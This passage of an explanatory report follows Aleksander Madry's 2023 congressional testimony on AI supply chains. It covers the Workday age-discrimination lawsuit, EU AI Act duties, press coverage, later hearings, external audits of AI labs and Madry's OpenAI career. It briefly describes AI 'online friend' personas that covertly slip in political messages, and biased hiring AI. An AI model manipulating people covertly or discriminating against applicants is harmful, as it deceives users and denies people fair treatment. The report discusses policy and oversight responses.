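More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the broader class actions that the plaintiffs want. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. The kind of layered chain Madry described helps Workday's defence, because the more the parts and settings vary, the harder it is for applicants to show that the same thing happened to all of them.

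Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It points out that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Since most job applications fail, that comparison is little help in judging whether the features reject older people more often. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

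### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, assigns duties in advance. It distinguishes the provider of a foundation model (a "general-purpose AI model" in the Act) from the provider of a finished system and from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The Act classes hiring software as high-risk.

| Party in the hiring example | Main duties | Apply from |
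|---|---|---|
| Foundation model's developer | Document the model, tell companies building on it what it can and cannot do, publish a summary of its training data | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Hiring tool's seller | Manage risks, check data quality, test the system, allow for human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Employer | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it, inform applicants | 2 December 2027 |

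The dates for hiring tools slipped by 16 months in 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The law will not take full effect until 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament updated in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo considers the requirements for high-risk systems excessive, and complains that lawmakers postponed the problem instead of fixing it.

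The Act gives the data curator no separate role and makes the system's provider responsible for data quality. Mills notes that a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on someone else's system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. An employer that used a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on the same duties as a company that sells hiring software.

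Requiring the provider to test the finished system addresses the weakness of auditing parts separately. It works less well for the employer Madry described, who combines several hiring models from different companies. Each seller would test its own product, but it is less clear who would have to test the combination.

The Act also entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, and they must ask the deployer for it. The employer therefore has to explain what the upstream models contributed, even though it knows the least about them.

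### Contracts and product liability

One could object that Madry's question is old. Products have long contained parts from many suppliers, and companies use contracts to settle in advance who pays when something goes wrong. For example, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to ask vendors how they test for bias and to require contractual assurances about discrimination. Product liability law can also make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof that it was careless, which removes the difficulty Madry raised about the duty of care.

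The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and can make the supplier of a defective component liable along with the manufacturer. A patient injured by a layered medical system will not have to work out which company was careless. But the directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination, so it would not help the rejected applicant.

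Contracts bind only the parties that sign them. A job applicant has no contract with the seller of an AI hiring tool, and the employer using the tool may have none with the foundation model's developer. A small employer may also have to accept the seller's standard terms. Even with a good contract, the employer must prove that the seller's component caused the problem, which is hard if the AI supply chain is non-modular.

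Still, the objection is largely right about who pays. In American hiring cases, the employer usually pays, perhaps along with its vendor, and a contract can shift the cost between them. But Madry also asked who should fix the problem, and the party that pays may be unable to. An employer can stop using a biased tool but cannot retrain the foundation model underneath. It can press its vendor, which can press the developer, but the developer has less reason to listen if the employer and vendor would both struggle to find another supplier.

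## What Madry asked of government and how it was received

Madry brought Congress more questions than proposals, and the requests in his written statement were fairly general. He gave "the highest priority" to reducing and monitoring the risks of AI, for example through audits. He wanted policymakers to help users check what AI produces and to reconsider what guarantees, if any, a system can offer about its answers. He also called for "a robust technical and legal framework" for decisions that AI systems make, and noted that researchers were still working on one. The statement contains no draft law or plan for a new agency, and it does not name an existing agency to take charge of AI.

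Madry left open practical details such as who would do the audits and what would happen to a company whose system failed one. His most useful warning for anyone drafting a bill is that policies which overlook the complexity of the AI supply chain "seem destined for failure". A legislator working on a bill about hiring software, for example, could check whether the bill requires anyone to test the assembled product or only its parts.

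### Questions before rules

Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, drew out a clearer position. He said Congress had been very reluctant to regulate social media, which left a few entrepreneurs to decide what content to allow and who could use their platforms, and he asked why AI would be any different.

According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Madry replied that regulation was "a very important tool" for keeping technology in line with society's interests. But he warned against "premature regulation", and added that even rushed rules might come too late because AI was moving so fast. He wanted government to begin by asking companies:

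- what they are doing, and why
- what objectives their algorithms have
- how anyone would know whether the algorithms achieve those objectives
- how government could have some say in choosing them.

He also wanted government to recognise that it could not "abdicate AI to the big tech", because the companies had different priorities. He said he would be extremely worried if that did not change. Connolly answered that he "wouldn't bet the farm" on rapid regulation from Washington. Madry said this was exactly what worried him, and that they should have the conversations they could have now.

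Starting with questions makes sense. Legislators can ask them without passing a law, and they will struggle to write a sensible rule about an algorithm if they do not know what it is supposed to achieve. But a company can answer without revealing much. A hiring software company might say that its algorithm finds the best candidates and that its own tests show that it succeeds. Checking that claim requires access to the tests or the software. Congressional committees can subpoena documents, but Madry did not suggest that they do so or say who would routinely collect the answers.

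His two remarks about speed are also in tension. If even rushed regulation may be too slow, waiting has a downside, and conversation does not bind anyone in the meantime.

### Government as a user of AI

Madry was more specific about how government could build its own expertise. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Eric Schmidt what had become of the recommendations of the national AI commission that Schmidt had worked on. Schmidt thought the government had adopted about half, and that the largest omission was a civilian version of the military academies, which would train people in technology in return for government service.

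Lynch wanted to start earlier, in schools. Schmidt invited Madry to comment, and Madry suggested that people learn AI best by applying it, so government should have them work on its own problems. He had been discussing this with the Defense Department. People could spend three to five years there and then take their experience back to the civilian economy, which was short of the same skills.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, later asked why the Defense Department, which had given the country the internet and GPS, now struggled to adopt new technology. Schmidt blamed 15-year procurement cycles and a promotion system that puts brilliant technical people on guard duty. Madry agreed, saying that "kind of silly" organisational problems had left the department "completely crippled in terms of adoption of AI". He helped lead a three-day MIT course on AI for national security leaders, and half of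 it was about management.

He added that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had done its part but should do more on generative language models. As he had disclosed, the agency was his largest federal funder, so he had an interest in its doing more. Self-interest is less of a concern with his complaint about adoption, because he said he had heard the same frustration from senior military leaders, and Schmidt described similar obstacles.

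Learning by doing is harder to reconcile with Madry's warning to Tim Burchett that AI sometimes fails without the user noticing, because a department that learns on the job will make some of its mistakes on real cases. Madry did not say where a department should start. Schmidt, answering a different question, expected the military to use AI for sensing and analysis for the time being, and said the technology was not ready to make a final life-critical decision. Sensing and analysis would be a reasonable starting point for civilian agencies too, with staff checking the results.

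Khanna also asked whether Silicon Valley would lead the world in AI. Madry said it would do a great job, but that the country should not "abdicate the progress" to Silicon Valley on such an important technology. Schmidt remarked that Madry was speaking as an MIT professor, and Madry agreed but added that he liked Silicon Valley.

Madry used "abdicate" with Connolly to talk about influence over what companies' algorithms are for, and with Khanna to talk about who develops the technology. These are separate issues, because a government could fund a lot of AI research without knowing what the companies are doing, or supervise them closely without building any AI itself.

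### Schmidt's and Hickok's alternatives

Schmidt wanted American companies and scientists to invent the future first, and members of Congress to then "work on the edges where you have misuse". He called competition with China a national emergency. He argued that Congress can regulate a system built in the United States but cannot pass a law to change one built in China.

Schmidt proposed more concrete rules than Madry did. He wanted platforms to know where their content came from and who their users were. He also wanted them to disclose how their algorithms work and to be held accountable if the algorithms behave differently from what the platforms disclosed. These rules would require platforms to answer some of the questions on Madry's list.

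Madry and Schmidt differed over where the harm comes from. Schmidt's approach works if companies' products are basically good and a few people abuse them. Madry's example was social media, where he thought the damage came from the product working as its makers intended. A feed that holds people's attention can do harm even if nobody misuses it. If AI is similar, correcting misuse won't fix the main problem.

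Merve Hickok wanted Congress to act at once and asked for legislation, more hearings, and expertise across the federal government. She also wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies operate, to finish its long-delayed rules for their use of AI. Press coverage collected by her organisation, CAIDP, also credits her with suggesting an "Algorithmic Safety Bureau". She pointed out that Congress could build on principles for trustworthy AI that administrations of both parties had already set out.

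Europe's experience gives some support to both Hickok and Madry. The EU passed a law that now places enforceable duties on the developers of foundation models, while Congress's conversations have produced no such duties. But the EU also had to postpone its rules for hiring tools, the sort of trouble Madry expected from regulating too early.

### Reactions in Congress

Kweisi Mfume said the hearing had "scared the hell out of me", particularly on national security. He was the only member to ask about the AI supply chain. After Madry explained it, Mfume said "I see. I see" and moved on to China's plan to dominate AI by 2030. Hickok came closest to supporting Madry's point, telling Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, that one system's mistaken decision could become another system's input and lock people out of opportunities.

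In his closing remarks, Connolly grouped Madry with Hickok as witnesses who had described "the need for some Federal intervention". Connolly wanted guidelines early and thought Congress might learn from the Europeans, even if it learned only what not to do. His description was fair to Madry, although it overlooked the difference between asking for a law and asking for questions to come first.

The next day, the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority published its own account of the hearing, *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), which quotes Madry only on how easy AI had become to use and how far it would spread. The quotation joins his opening lines to his closing remark about an inflection point without marking the cut of several minutes between them, which contained his whole supply-chain argument. The summary also omits his wish to question companies. It quotes Schmidt on correcting misuse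 at the edges and does not mention Hickok, the Democrats' witness.

### How the press reported it

MIT News, which belongs to Madry's employer, gave the most accurate account of his position. It described questions to companies as "a precursor to regulation", which matches his view that the questions should come first. It also reported that he asked about the "purpose and explainability" of algorithms, but his questions in the transcript are about their purpose and whether they achieve it.

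Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech* presents Madry's call for questions as a call for regulation. It reports that he pressed the government to "step up" and regulate AI companies. He did say "step up", but he was answering Nancy Mace's question about social media, and he went on to speak of government "involvement". The article then quotes his hope that government would not repeat its approach to social media, followed by "If that doesn't change, I'm extremely worried." In the transcript, his warning about premature regulation and his list of questions come between those two sentences, and "that" refers to the government's tone and its willingness to leave AI to the companies.

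A reporter in the room could easily have heard it that way, because Madry had praised regulation and then said he was worried that it would not come quickly. But the article did not mention that he also warned against rushing it.

MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the witnesses "unanimously agreed" that AI needed guardrails before widespread deployment. The transcript does not show this. Hickok wanted guardrails, but Schmidt wanted companies to build the technology and government to correct misuse. Scott Crowder of IBM talked mostly about quantum computing, though he also recommended ethics boards inside companies and an "appropriate regulatory environment". Madry thought wide deployment had already begun. MeriTalk covered Madry's supply-chain argument, which Courthouse News left out, but quoted his written statement as though he had spoken it.

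According to MIT News, a Politico newsletter by Mohar Chatterjee about large companies' dominance of generative AI covered the same argument, quoting Madry's prediction that "very few players will be able to compete".

Mace and Connolly also submitted written follow-up questions for Madry. The printed record lists the questions but doesn't reproduce them or any answers, and the House Oversight Committee's page for the hearing has one document for each witness. Any answers he gave might supply the detail that his testimony lacks.

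### Later hearings and outside audits

Mace held the additional AI hearings she had promised. Other witnesses had also raised the subjects they covered, so the hearings are not evidence of Madry's influence.

In September 2023 the subcommittee examined federal agencies' use of AI. According to the House Oversight Committee's summary, Mace demanded to know why OMB's guidance to agencies was two years late, a delay Hickok had complained about in March. In December the subcommittee examined President Biden's executive order on AI. Mace stressed the need to recruit and keep AI experts, as Schmidt and Madry had, according to the committee's *Mace Opens Hearing on White House Policy on AI* (2023).

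The title of the next hearing, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), suggests that by March 2024 the majority was worried about too much government action. Mace presided over two more hearings in 2025, the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in June and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Shaping Tomorrow* in September. The AI supply chain does not appear in any of the three titles.

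Audits, the most specific request in Madry's written statement, have made more progress. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement is a pilot, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. On 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work without them.

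Audits of the largest suppliers could catch a flaw in a foundation model before it reaches thousands of products. But they would not cover a hiring tool that someone else builds from several models, and Madry told the subcommittee that such systems would be harder to audit.

### The Senate testimony of June 2023

Madry testified again on 13 June 2023, this time to a Senate subcommittee on human rights and the law. He disclosed in a footnote to his statement that he had recently gone on leave from MIT to work at OpenAI, and that he was speaking for himself, not the company.

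Madry then turned to persuasion and fraud. He described an AI system that poses as an online friend, chats about sports and films, and occasionally slips in a political message. One person could run thousands of these friends, and as far as he knew, that would be legal.

This time he suggested specific rules. He said companies might have to label AI-generated content shown to consumers, although he warned that people could learn to ignore the labels, as they ignore cookie notices. He also said providers of sufficiently capable AI might have to identify their clients, watch for suspicious activity and report it to bodies such as the FBI, much as banks do under money-laundering law. He suggested incentives or mandates for tools that show where content came from, because he thought market incentives were too weak. His statement did not discuss the concentration of suppliers.

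### His career at OpenAI

At OpenAI, Madry set up the Preparedness team, which evaluated models for "catastrophic risks" before release. The company moved him to another job in 2024, and accounts of the move differ in tone. Palazzolo's story was headlined *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* summarizes that story and mentions a "bigger role within the research organization". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Madry's new research project very important, according to Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*. Fortune (2025) described the job as related to AI reasoning, with safety as a related part.

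Madry resigned from OpenAI in May 2026, according to *Prioridad central* (2026), a report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. He planned a venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which summarises a story in The Verge. La Nación reported on 23 October that he was returning to OpenAI to work with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, amid growing concern about AI's progress.

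While he was away, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Does the OpenAI job weaken his argument?

Madry's career has little bearing on whether his March claims were true. Other researchers have since measured how often models make the same errors and how concentrated the suppliers are, and their results do not depend on his motives. Neither the House transcript nor his written statement indicates that he was already dealing with OpenAI in March. If he was, members would have wanted to know. But his testimony hardly favoured his future employer, since he used OpenAI as his main example of a supplier that others depended on and told Congress not to leave AI to such companies.

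The June proposals deserve more suspicion. OpenAI can afford to identify its customers and monitor what they do. A developer that publishes an open-weight model cannot monitor the copies that others run, so a strict version of the rule could drive such developers out of the market and leave buyers with fewer suppliers. There is no evidence that Madry intended this, and preventing fraud is a good enough reason to propose the rule. He had also told senators about his job, so they could take it into account.

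His move also slightly supports what he and others had said in March. Schmidt had told the subcommittee that Madry could speak about working at a university without access to the largest models. Hickok had said that the brightest minds sometimes have to go to a handful of companies, labs and campuses to do their research, and three months later Madry was at one of those companies.

Madry's time at OpenAI illustrates why he wanted audits. A company can create a safety team, replace its head and reorganise it, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the team has become weaker. In August 2026 a newspaper and OpenAI disagreed about whether Madry's old team still existed.
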